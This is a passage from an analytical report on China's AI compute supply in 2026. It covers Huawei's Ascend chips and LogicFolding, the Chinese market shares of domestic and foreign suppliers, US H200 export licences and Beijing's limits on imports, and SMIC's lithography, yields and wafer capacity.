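After that, the same method becomes harder because a larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory. Nvidia's packages will grow too, since TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

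Huawei's SuperPoDs are smaller than Xu promised. He had said they would have 8,192 chips in the 950 generation and 15,488 in the 960. The system that Wang presented in 2026 has at most 4,096 chips, up from 1,024 in the previous generation, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A single pod of the Atlas 950 design has exactly 1,024 chips, which suggests that Huawei has so far delivered single pods rather than the full eight-pod system.

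The new system can perform a total of 8 quintillion 8-bit operations a second. Xu had promised that much for the previous generation, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, and 30 quintillion for its successor. Huawei (2026) markets the new system in English as the Atlas 960E, so a larger Atlas 960 may still follow.

A smaller pod may work better. The 960E turns electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the chip, which lets 5,500 optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei claims this saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. Reliability matters greatly in a machine with thousands of chips, and Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell rack. Huawei plans to sell an air-cooled version in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the third.

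Customers who want more than 4,096 chips can join several SuperPoDs through an additional network. Huawei says one such design can connect up to 512,000 chips and another up to a million. A cluster of 512,000 would take about a third of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so chip production is likely to limit Huawei's customers long before the network does.

### LogicFolding

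Huawei aims to make up for SMIC's low transistor density by stacking logic dies on top of each other. In May 2026 He Tingbo presented the technique, called LogicFolding, for the company at a circuits conference in Shanghai. Huawei (2026) expects it to bring the company's best chips to the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

In an ordinary chip, all the transistors lie in one layer, and some signals travel a long way across the die. Electrical resistance slows them, so designers add small amplifying circuits called buffers, which take up space and use power. LogicFolding divides a block of circuitry between two dies. The manufacturer presses the dies together to join tiny copper pads on their surfaces, a method called hybrid bonding. A signal that would have crossed the die can instead travel a short distance vertically. The slowest signal path limits a chip's clock speed, so shortening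 that path can make the whole chip faster.

Stacking could also help with memory. Data enters an ordinary logic die at its edges. Doubling the die's length and width quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the edge, so computing capacity grows faster than the supply of data. If manufacturers bonded memory directly above or below the logic, data could enter across the whole surface, and the supply would grow in proportion to the area.

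The first product is a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in autumn 2026. Before the launch, Huawei reported 54% more transistors per square millimetre than in its 2025 chip, a 13% higher peak clock speed and 41% lower power use. At the launch, Huawei put the density gain at 55% and the power savings at 66% for the part of the chip that runs AI models, 58% for graphics and 41% for the fastest processor cores (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

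An independent teardown confirms that Huawei stacked two dies, though the lower one does little calculating. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and found most of the calculating circuits on the upper die. The lower die holds memory caches and input-output circuits, and seems to use an older SMIC process. The American company AMD already sells processors with a separate cache die bonded to the main one. Huawei went further by spreading each major block over both dies and using much denser connections.

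Opinions differ on how significant this is. When Huawei first presented the idea, G. Dan Hutcheson (2026) of the analysis firm TechInsights wrote in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that "there's little new here". But the American chip designer Qualcomm apparently sees some value in it. Qualcomm will license the patents behind LogicFolding, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Downing (2026) in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*.

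Huawei calculated its 54% increase in transistor density, from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, by counting the transistors of both dies against the footprint of one. If each die covers the whole footprint, the density is 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, nearly a quarter less than before. Folding can make a chip faster and reduce its power use, but it uses more silicon, so it does not help a country that is short of wafers to make more chips.

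Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, and an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. The dies of an AI chip are also much larger, and a defect in either one ruins the pair. Huawei intends to gain experience on several more generations of phone chips first. It said in September 2026 that "Tau scaling" had brought the Ascend 960 forward, but it uses that term for every way of reducing delay, from transistors to networks, and LogicFolding is only one of them.

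Nvidia is likely to get there first, with its Feynman chips in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that their two stacked layers will have a density of more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the process that SMIC will probably use for the Ascend 970 that year. Huawei's target for its phone chips in 2031 is 400 million, which would still be below the estimate for Feynman three years earlier. That estimate assumes that both layers use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, but Nvidia could choose an older process for one of them, which would reduce its lead.

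Still, LogicFolding is a sensible bet for Huawei because it depends on expertise and equipment that China has or can buy. Chinese companies such as JCET have decades of experience in packaging, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. US rules do not cover most of the machines needed for bonding two layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The US rules do cover some equipment that Huawei would need to go beyond two layers, which its 2031 target may require.

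### A protected home market

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing urges Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Huawei and its Chinese rivals can therefore sell chips that would struggle against Nvidia's in an open market. The income pays for the next generation, and each large customer finds hardware and software faults, which the supplier can then fix.

Chinese suppliers' share of the market is growing quickly. In June 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce published the following estimates for China's AI server market, reported by Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*:

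| Source of the chips | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |
| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

IDC, which counts AI cards, put Nvidia's share at 57% and Huawei's at 21% in 2025. These figures differ from TrendForce's, perhaps partly because TrendForce measures the server market. The foreign share is falling in TrendForce's series, but its exact level is uncertain.

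Jensen Huang's remark that China was "very, very close" fits this argument. He had an interest in selling to China, but few people knew the Chinese market better. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026), so he no longer speaks for the company.

A rising market share does not prove that Chinese chips have become competitive. If a government shuts out the leading supplier, the others gain share even if they neither improve their chips nor make more of them. Protection does not create factories, either. The Straits Times reported that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, which suggests that it has no chips to spare.

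The price rise also weakens one of Huawei's better comparisons with Nvidia, that the 950DT matches the B300 in memory speed per dollar. If Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 predates the increase, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and offers more than a third less memory speed per dollar than the B300.

### Good enough for what?

For Chinese companies that want to run models, the alternative to an Ascend is often a weaker Nvidia chip or none. An Ascend is therefore worth buying if it can run a useful model at a cost the customer can afford, even if it doesn't beat the B300. Using more chips takes more electricity, but McGuire judges that China has plenty.

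DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. They would equal 80,000 of Nvidia's B300s in memory speed, but only about 24,000 in 4-bit arithmetic. Either way, the installation would be very large and could serve a popular model. But it would also take half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, which limits the supply for everyone else.

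The case is weaker for training. Leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia chips and then run them on Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times. Wang said in September 2026 that clusters of 100,000 chips had become standard for training the largest models. A cluster of that size would provide about 100,000 H100e with Ascend 960DTs, but 390,000 with the average Nvidia chip of 2026, before counting any difference in software or networks.

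A Chinese laboratory could train a strong model on the smaller cluster, perhaps one that matches the American frontier of a year or two earlier. That would be good enough for many businesses. But a laboratory trying to release the best model in the world would have only about a quarter of its rival's computing power from the same number of chips.

The standard for "good enough" also rises as people use AI more. 杨 reported that Wang put China's consumption at about 500 trillion tokens a day and predicted it would reach a million trillion by 2030, 2,000 times as much. Huawei sells the hardware, so it has a reason to predict high demand.

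At MiniMax's rate of 1,589 tokens a second, each 950DT would produce about 137 million tokens a day, so producing even the current 500 trillion a day would take 3.6 million of these chips. The real need is smaller, because such counts usually include the text that users send in, which chips process much faster than they generate answers. But 3.6 million is about eleven times as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so supply may fall short even if the chip is good enough for Chinese needs.

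## The case that imported chips would close the gap

If China's main handicap in AI is that its factories cannot make enough good chips, buying foreign chips removes that handicap at once. An Nvidia chip comes with logic dies from TSMC, South Korean or American memory, and software that developers already know. The buyer needs only money, a data centre and electricity, and does not have to wait for SMIC to improve its manufacturing or for CXMT to produce more HBM.

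Chinese companies have relied on imports for years. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped more AI cards to China in 2025 than all Chinese makers combined, although US rules then allowed only weakened chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, Nvidia's best until late 2024. By McGuire's comparison, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. It also contains a type of HBM that US rules don't allow companies to sell to China on its own.

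Chinese AI companies want to buy these chips, and American critics want to ban the sales, because both think the chips would make a large difference. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026, the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger said that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Lawmakers and expert witnesses there doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they warned against giving it more access to advanced chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

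Both sides have an interest in describing the chips as powerful, because the Chinese companies need permission to buy them and the critics need support for a ban. Prices in China are better evidence. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans from China. These are asking prices from a single source, and buyers may have paid less. Still, such a steep rise in the price of a two-year-old chip suggests that customers cannot easily do without it.

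### Three million H200s

In December 2025 McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exports three million H200 chips to China in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 exports alone would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, even if Huawei met his aggressive forecast.

Later production estimates support the first part of this. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at about the same speed, so each one counts as one H100e. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 0.88 million H100e. Adding three million H200s would bring the total to 3.88 million H100e, 4.4 times Huawei's output alone.

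Nvidia's output for 2026 is about 23 million H100e on the same basis, and three million H200s are 13% of that. McGuire gives 9% because he expected Nvidia to make more chips and faster ones. He assumed it would make 6.75 million chips in 2026, a fifth of them from the next generation. His 9% implies that those 6.75 million chips equal about 33 million H200s, or nearly five H200s each. Epoch AI's later estimate is for fewer chips and slower ones.

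The date of 2028 or 2029 is less certain. The four million Ascend 950s in McGuire's aggressive forecast for 2027 would equal about 2 million H100e, a third less than the imports. But Huawei now plans to release the faster Ascend 960 early in 2027. Each one would equal about one H200, so Huawei could match the imports by making three million of them, twice as many chips as Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.

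Three million chips was a reasonable estimate of Chinese companies' demand, since companies asked the US government for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, so selling China even 9% of its computing power would have only partly restored that trade.

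Supplying that many chips would have been harder. Three million H200s would equal about half the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 but only 13% of their computing power, because Nvidia's average chip is almost four times as fast as an H200. An H200 has six stacks of HBM and a Blackwell has eight, so the memory in three million H200s would be enough for more than two million Blackwells if the stacks were interchangeable. In November 2025, Nvidia named memory and foundry capacity among the limits on its production, according to VectorShift, a software company that publishes summaries of earnings calls. Unless Nvidia could obtain more of both, large sales to China would have left fewer chips for American customers.

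Three million H200s would also have been expensive. A year before the October 2026 quote, before the price tripled, an eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan, or 250,000 yuan per chip. At that price, three million chips would cost more than $100 billion. In November 2025 Nvidia estimated its whole potential market in China at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia would presumably charge less than a mainland reseller, but probably not so much less that the cost would be unimportant.

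### How much of the gap imports could close

Three million H200s would take China from a very small supply of new compute to a moderate one. Nvidia's output would be about six times the combined supply from Huawei and imports, compared with 26 times Huawei's output alone. But China would have to buy about 11 million H200s for that combined supply to equal the rest of Nvidia's output, at 12 million H100e each. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to a sale of almost half of Nvidia's computing power.

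A fixed number of H200s would also help China less each year. McGuire's 4.5 million for 2027 would be 50% more than in 2026, but he estimates that their share of Nvidia's output would fall from 9% to 3% because Nvidia's other chips would be much faster by then. To keep its position, China would need more H200s each year or permission to buy newer chips.

Imports could do more for individual companies. McGuire imagines Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each receiving 750,000 H200s in 2026 and installing them in a single data centre of its own. Each data centre would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when McGuire wrote, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

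The American sites have grown since then. A single data centre can now hold more than 400,000 Blackwells, according to Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A B300, one of the fastest Blackwells, does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200, so 400,000 of them would equal about a million H200s. A Chinese site with 750,000 H200s would be somewhat less powerful, but of the same order of magnitude.

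The argument for imports is most convincing for single training runs. A developer usually trains a large model on one cluster, so with imported chips a few Chinese companies could have as much compute for a run as their American rivals, even if China's total remained far smaller. They would still have less for experiments and for running models, because an American company can own several such clusters.

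McGuire also expects imports to matter outside China. He found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large cluster of AI chips in a foreign data centre. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much as their Chinese competitors on building AI data centres, and Goldman Sachs expected them to be spending nine times as much by 2027. McGuire blames the shortage of chips for most of this difference. If he is right, Chinese companies would build much more once they could buy Nvidia chips. They could then offer cheap, subsidised computing power in developing countries, where American companies have had little competition from China, using either the imported H200s or the Huawei chips that the imports freed up.

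Imports would not improve China's own chips, and either government could stop them at any time. Imported chips already in China would keep working, but companies could not add more or replace the ones that failed.

### The argument over dependence

Nvidia and the Trump administration have argued that selling chips to China is good for the United States. Chinese laboratories that use Nvidia chips keep writing programs for CUDA and have less reason to buy from Huawei. The revenue helps pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales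 of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

The part about research money is fairly weak. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion at a yearly rate. The $50 billion market it saw in China would add about 12%, and Nvidia can clearly pay for its research without it. If a shortage of parts limits production, some chips sold to China would replace sales to other customers.

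The argument about dependence is stronger, though less so while chips are scarce. H200s would reduce Huawei's sales only if customers bought them instead of Ascends. In 2026 Huawei could sell every AI chip it made and raised its prices, so customers would have used most imported chips alongside Ascends. The damage would have come more slowly. A laboratory with enough Nvidia chips has little reason to spend its engineers' time on Huawei's software, and Huawei would hear less about faults from its most demanding customers.

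If Chinese companies build their plans around Nvidia chips, the US government can also threaten to disrupt those plans by stopping the supply. McGuire objects that China would already have received a great deal of compute before any cutoff, and could use it to train models and build data centres abroad.

The Chinese government accepts much of what Huang says about dependence but draws the opposite conclusion. According to The Straits Times, it worries that a flood of American processors would hold back the domestic chip industry it has long tried to build. Officials have also said that American chips could be a cybersecurity risk. The companies the government regulates have different interests. Alibaba and ByteDance benefit now from every good chip they can buy, while most of the harm from a weaker domestic industry would come later and fall on others.

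Beijing has compromised by letting in some foreign chips for training and reserving inference for Chinese ones. Analysts described this policy to the South China Morning Post as a way to ease the shortage of training chips while domestic makers catch up (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). If it works, the imports would help China avoid dependence, the reverse of what Huang predicts. Huang's prediction depends on Chinese companies continuing to buy for years, until leaving Nvidia becomes expensive. The Chinese government has tried to prevent that by keeping the purchases small.

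### The H20 in 2025

The trade in the H20 had already shown that US permission was not enough. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, and sales stopped. In July the government said it would grant licences. In August it announced a plan to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in exchange for 15% of the proceeds, as Fortune (2025) reported.

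Nvidia thought it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems went away. It left these sales out of its forecast, partly because the government had not yet published a rule on the 15%. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth that quarter, according to VectorShift. *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter as $57 billion. The large orders never came, and Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition within China.

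McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He reasoned that China was too short of chips to sensibly turn any away, so the government either did not understand how serious the shortage was or, much more likely, was holding out for something better.

The next year gave him reason to doubt that. In December 2025 the United States offered China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and Beijing kept most of those chips out too. The terms it eventually set, which allowed a limited number of H200s and only for training, look more like a policy to protect Chinese chipmakers than an attempt to hold out for Blackwell chips.

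### The H200 from approval to halt

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned President Trump's December 2025 announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026 and began to review export applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. A seller had to show that the exports would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

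The bureau approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the number companies had asked for. Tencent and its subsidiaries could receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all these chips were about as fast as an H200, they would match the computing power of Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026.

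Beijing did not let the chips in. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether the government would allow imports.

The first sign of change came on 8 July, when the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why a Chinese chip would not be suitable. The government had not settled on a total, but it might be under 200,000. Six days later Kessler told Congress that a "trivial" quantity of chips had already reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

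The first deliveries of any size became public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland. (The House records give Tencent a higher limit, perhaps because they include its subsidiaries.)

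Regulators told the companies that they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. But Hong Kong does not have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting there, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. An H200 can draw 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts for the chips alone.

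Meanwhile, Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Washington had approved about 880,000 chips by May, while Beijing was considering fewer than 200,000, so Beijing set the tighter limit for most of 2026.

Nvidia itself halted the trade. On 17 November 2026 Kress, who had become acting chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper-generation chips, such as the H200, to China. Its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

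Nvidia may have stopped the sales for several reasons. Huang had lobbied for them and was no longer there to defend them. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement, and its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company may also have seen little point in sending more chips when hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong.

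### How many chips arrived

There is no official count of imported H200s, but two sources give roughly the same number. One is a November Reuters report that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. If "several" means three to six, that makes 30,000 to 60,000 chips. A small number of others came through intermediaries.

The other source is Nvidia's revenue. Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia's August forecast had assumed no revenue from data centre processors in China. The sales made up only 2.2% of its data centre revenue for the quarter, but they were 48 times its H20 sales of a year earlier.

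Nvidia has not published a price, so the number of chips behind the $2.4 billion has to be estimated. On 21 October a university paid, or agreed to pay, 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). At that price, Nvidia would have sold about 37,000 chips. At the mainland price of a year earlier, under $40,000 a chip, it would have sold more than 60,000. Nvidia's own price was probably lower than either, because both include a reseller's margin, but even at $24,000 a chip the total would be only 100,000. Some of the chips may have gone no further than Hong Kong.

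The revenue looks too low for the reported stockpile there. If Nvidia had been paid for all 600,000 chips by 25 October, the average price would have been $4,000, which is implausibly low. Nvidia must therefore not have counted most of the stockpile as sold, unless Reuters' two sources overstated its size.

About 50,000 is thus a fair guess for the number of H200s that reached the mainland by November, although it could be wrong by tens of thousands. The table shows what this and larger numbers would mean for the gap in 2026, if every imported chip counts as one H100e:

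| Imports added to Huawei's output | H200s | Total (million H100e) | Nvidia's output as a multiple of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 | 26 |
| Estimated deliveries to the mainland | 50,000 | 0.93 | 25 |
| Highest total Beijing was reported to be considering | 200,000 | 1.08 | 21 |
| US licences approved by May 2026 | 879,868 | 1.76 | 13 |
| McGuire's scenario | 3 million | 3.88 | 6 |

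The chips that arrived barely changed the national total and did less for individual companies than McGuire had imagined. A delivery of 10,000 H200s is a useful addition to a laboratory's hardware, but it is only a tenth of the 100,000-chip cluster that Huawei calls standard for training the largest models.

A weaker Nvidia product might add more computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, Reuters reported in October. McGuire estimates that the H200 has about nine times the processing power that the export thresholds allow. If the RTX Pro 5500 comes close to that limit, three million of them would do as much arithmetic as roughly 330,000 H200s. They would be spread over many more machines, which would make them less convenient for training, and the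 orders may not all be filled. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, though a US rule of November 2026 restricts this.

Nvidia had not announced any new H200 shipments by early December, and Washington had become less favourable to them. Two days after Kress spoke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records and pointed out that Alibaba and Tencent were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The largest supply still within China's reach was the stock in Hong Kong. If the reported 600,000 chips are there and their licences allow them to cross to the mainland, Beijing could add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's yearly output by letting them in.

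## Whether Chinese foundries can make enough advanced chips

With so few H200s arriving, most of China's new AI chips have to come from Chinese factories. Memory limits Huawei's output in 2026 more than logic dies do, but Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Huawei will need many more logic dies to pair with the added memory. SMIC, which makes most of these dies, has to work without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC uses.

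### How SMIC prints small features

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and projects a reduced image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material on it, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. For closely spaced lines, the narrowest width a machine can print in one exposure is:

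width = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35, hence the name "immersion" lithography. Their theoretical resolution limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an NA of 0.33 the limit is about 10 nanometres. In practice both limits are somewhat higher.

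The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide, with gaps about as wide between them (the name of a process no longer describes any real dimension). An EUV machine can print these wires in one exposure. SMIC has only DUV machines, so it has to divide the pattern among several masks and print later lines into the gaps between earlier ones, a technique called multiple patterning.

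Every extra exposure takes time. The Dutch company ASML, which makes nearly all the world's immersion machines, sells one that exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. If a layer needs four exposures, that machine can finish the layer on only about 82 wafers an hour. The wafers also need more etching and cleaning, and each step can spoil some dies. If 30 extra steps each left 99% of the dies unharmed, only 74% would survive all of them.

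The exposures also have to line up. ASML's machine aligns them to within 2.5 nanometres, so a gap meant to be 20 nanometres wide could come out at 17.5 or 22.5. Wires that are too close together can slow each other's signals or touch. A manufacturer can avoid some of this error by coating the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removing the line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one. This takes fewer exposures but more deposition and etching.

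In December 2025 TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9030 processor on a new process, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as more advanced than SMIC's 7-nanometre process, N+2, but still well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The extra work makes SMIC's chips expensive. *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, an undated press report reposted on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, predicted that SMIC would charge about 50% more than TSMC for a 5-nanometre process.

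### What half the density means

N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures. N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million.

The ratio is less certain than it looks. Huawei counts 155 million transistors per square millimetre in its 2025 phone chip, which SMIC made on the same N+3 process. The two figures presumably use different counting methods, and a fair comparison must use the same method for both companies.

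Smaller transistors leave room for more arithmetic units. They also tend to use less energy each time they switch, so more of them can run within the same power limit.

But density explains only part of the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Rubin does 17.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the Ascend 950. Its logic dies have about twice the area and its transistors are about twice as dense, so it has roughly four times as many transistors. The remaining factor of four must come from other differences. Epoch AI also cites the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed, the power supply and the data paths to explain the Ascend's smaller gap with the B300. If SMIC matched TSMC's density and Huawei changed nothing else, Rubin would still be almost nine times as fast.

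### Why large dies fail more often

Dust and process errors leave defects scattered over a wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die. If the defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the average number of defects per square millimetre, A is the die's area, and e is about 2.718. A die has D × A defects on average, and the formula gives the chance that it has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a 50% yield becomes 25%.

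Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, as an example. If 70% of these dies work, there are about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, or one for every 384 square millimetres. The table applies the same rate to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Die area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer | Share of two-die stacks that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
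| 137 (Kirin 9020) | 70% | 459 | 321 | 49% |
| 400 (Ascend 950) | 35% | 143 | 51 | 12% |
| 665 (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 80 | 14 | 3% |
| 800 (near the maximum) | 12% | 65 | 8 | under 2% |

At this defect rate, a wafer would supply enough dies for seven Ascend 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s, which both use two dies per chip. Each 950 is about a third weaker than a 910C by the measure in the US export rules, but a wafer would make 3.6 times as many of them and so provide about 2.4 times as much computing power. This would explain why Huawei shrank the dies.

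The last column assumes that the manufacturer stacks two dies without testing them first, so one bad die wastes a good one. Some bonding machines can pick out dies that have passed a test, which avoids most of this loss. Testing the dies before stacking may be difficult with LogicFolding, because each die holds only part of a circuit and may not work alone.

The 70% is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. The yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would be 13% if only half the phone dies worked, and 74% if 90% of them did.

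Real defects also tend to cluster, so more large dies escape them than the formula predicts. An AI chip consists largely of identical units, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slower version. However, the formula ignores dies that have no defect but run too slowly or need too much voltage.

### How many wafers China has

The few published estimates of SMIC's yields are low. In an article on the Chinese chip designer Cambricon's plans for 2026, Tom's Hardware put the yield of Cambricon's AI chips at SMIC at about 20%. The report on SemiWiki expected about 30% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. It is hard to judge the process from these figures without knowing the size of the dies. If SMIC's phone chips yielded 70%, the formula would predict a 20% yield for a die of about 620 square millimetres. A 20% yield on a small die would indicate serious problems with the process.

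Estimates of how many wafers SMIC can process differ even more. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative.

Five months later, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. These figures are presumably monthly. Unused factory capacity may explain part of the difference from the earlier figure, but it hardly explains a gap of more than twofold.

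Either way, advanced chips take up a small part of SMIC's capacity. TrendForce put that capacity at 1.059 million wafers a month at the end of 2025, measured in the older 8-inch size. That equals about 470,000 of the 12-inch wafers common in advanced factories, so even SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month would be about a tenth of the total.

Huawei needs comparatively few wafers. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would require 2.14 million working dies. At 51 working dies per wafer, that is about 3,500 wafers a month. If a fifth of the chips fail during packaging, as Epoch assumes for earlier Ascend chips, Huawei would need about 4,400 wafers a month.

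Phone chips need more wafers than the Ascend. If Huawei ordered 40 million processors the size of the Kirin 9020 a year, they would take about 10,400 wafers a month. Together, the two products would use a quarter of SMIC's 2026 capacity as estimated by SemiAnalysis, but three-quarters of the national output that Nikkei reported. Cambricon and other customers would have to share the rest. Uncertainty about capacity therefore matters more than uncertainty about the Ascend's exact yield.

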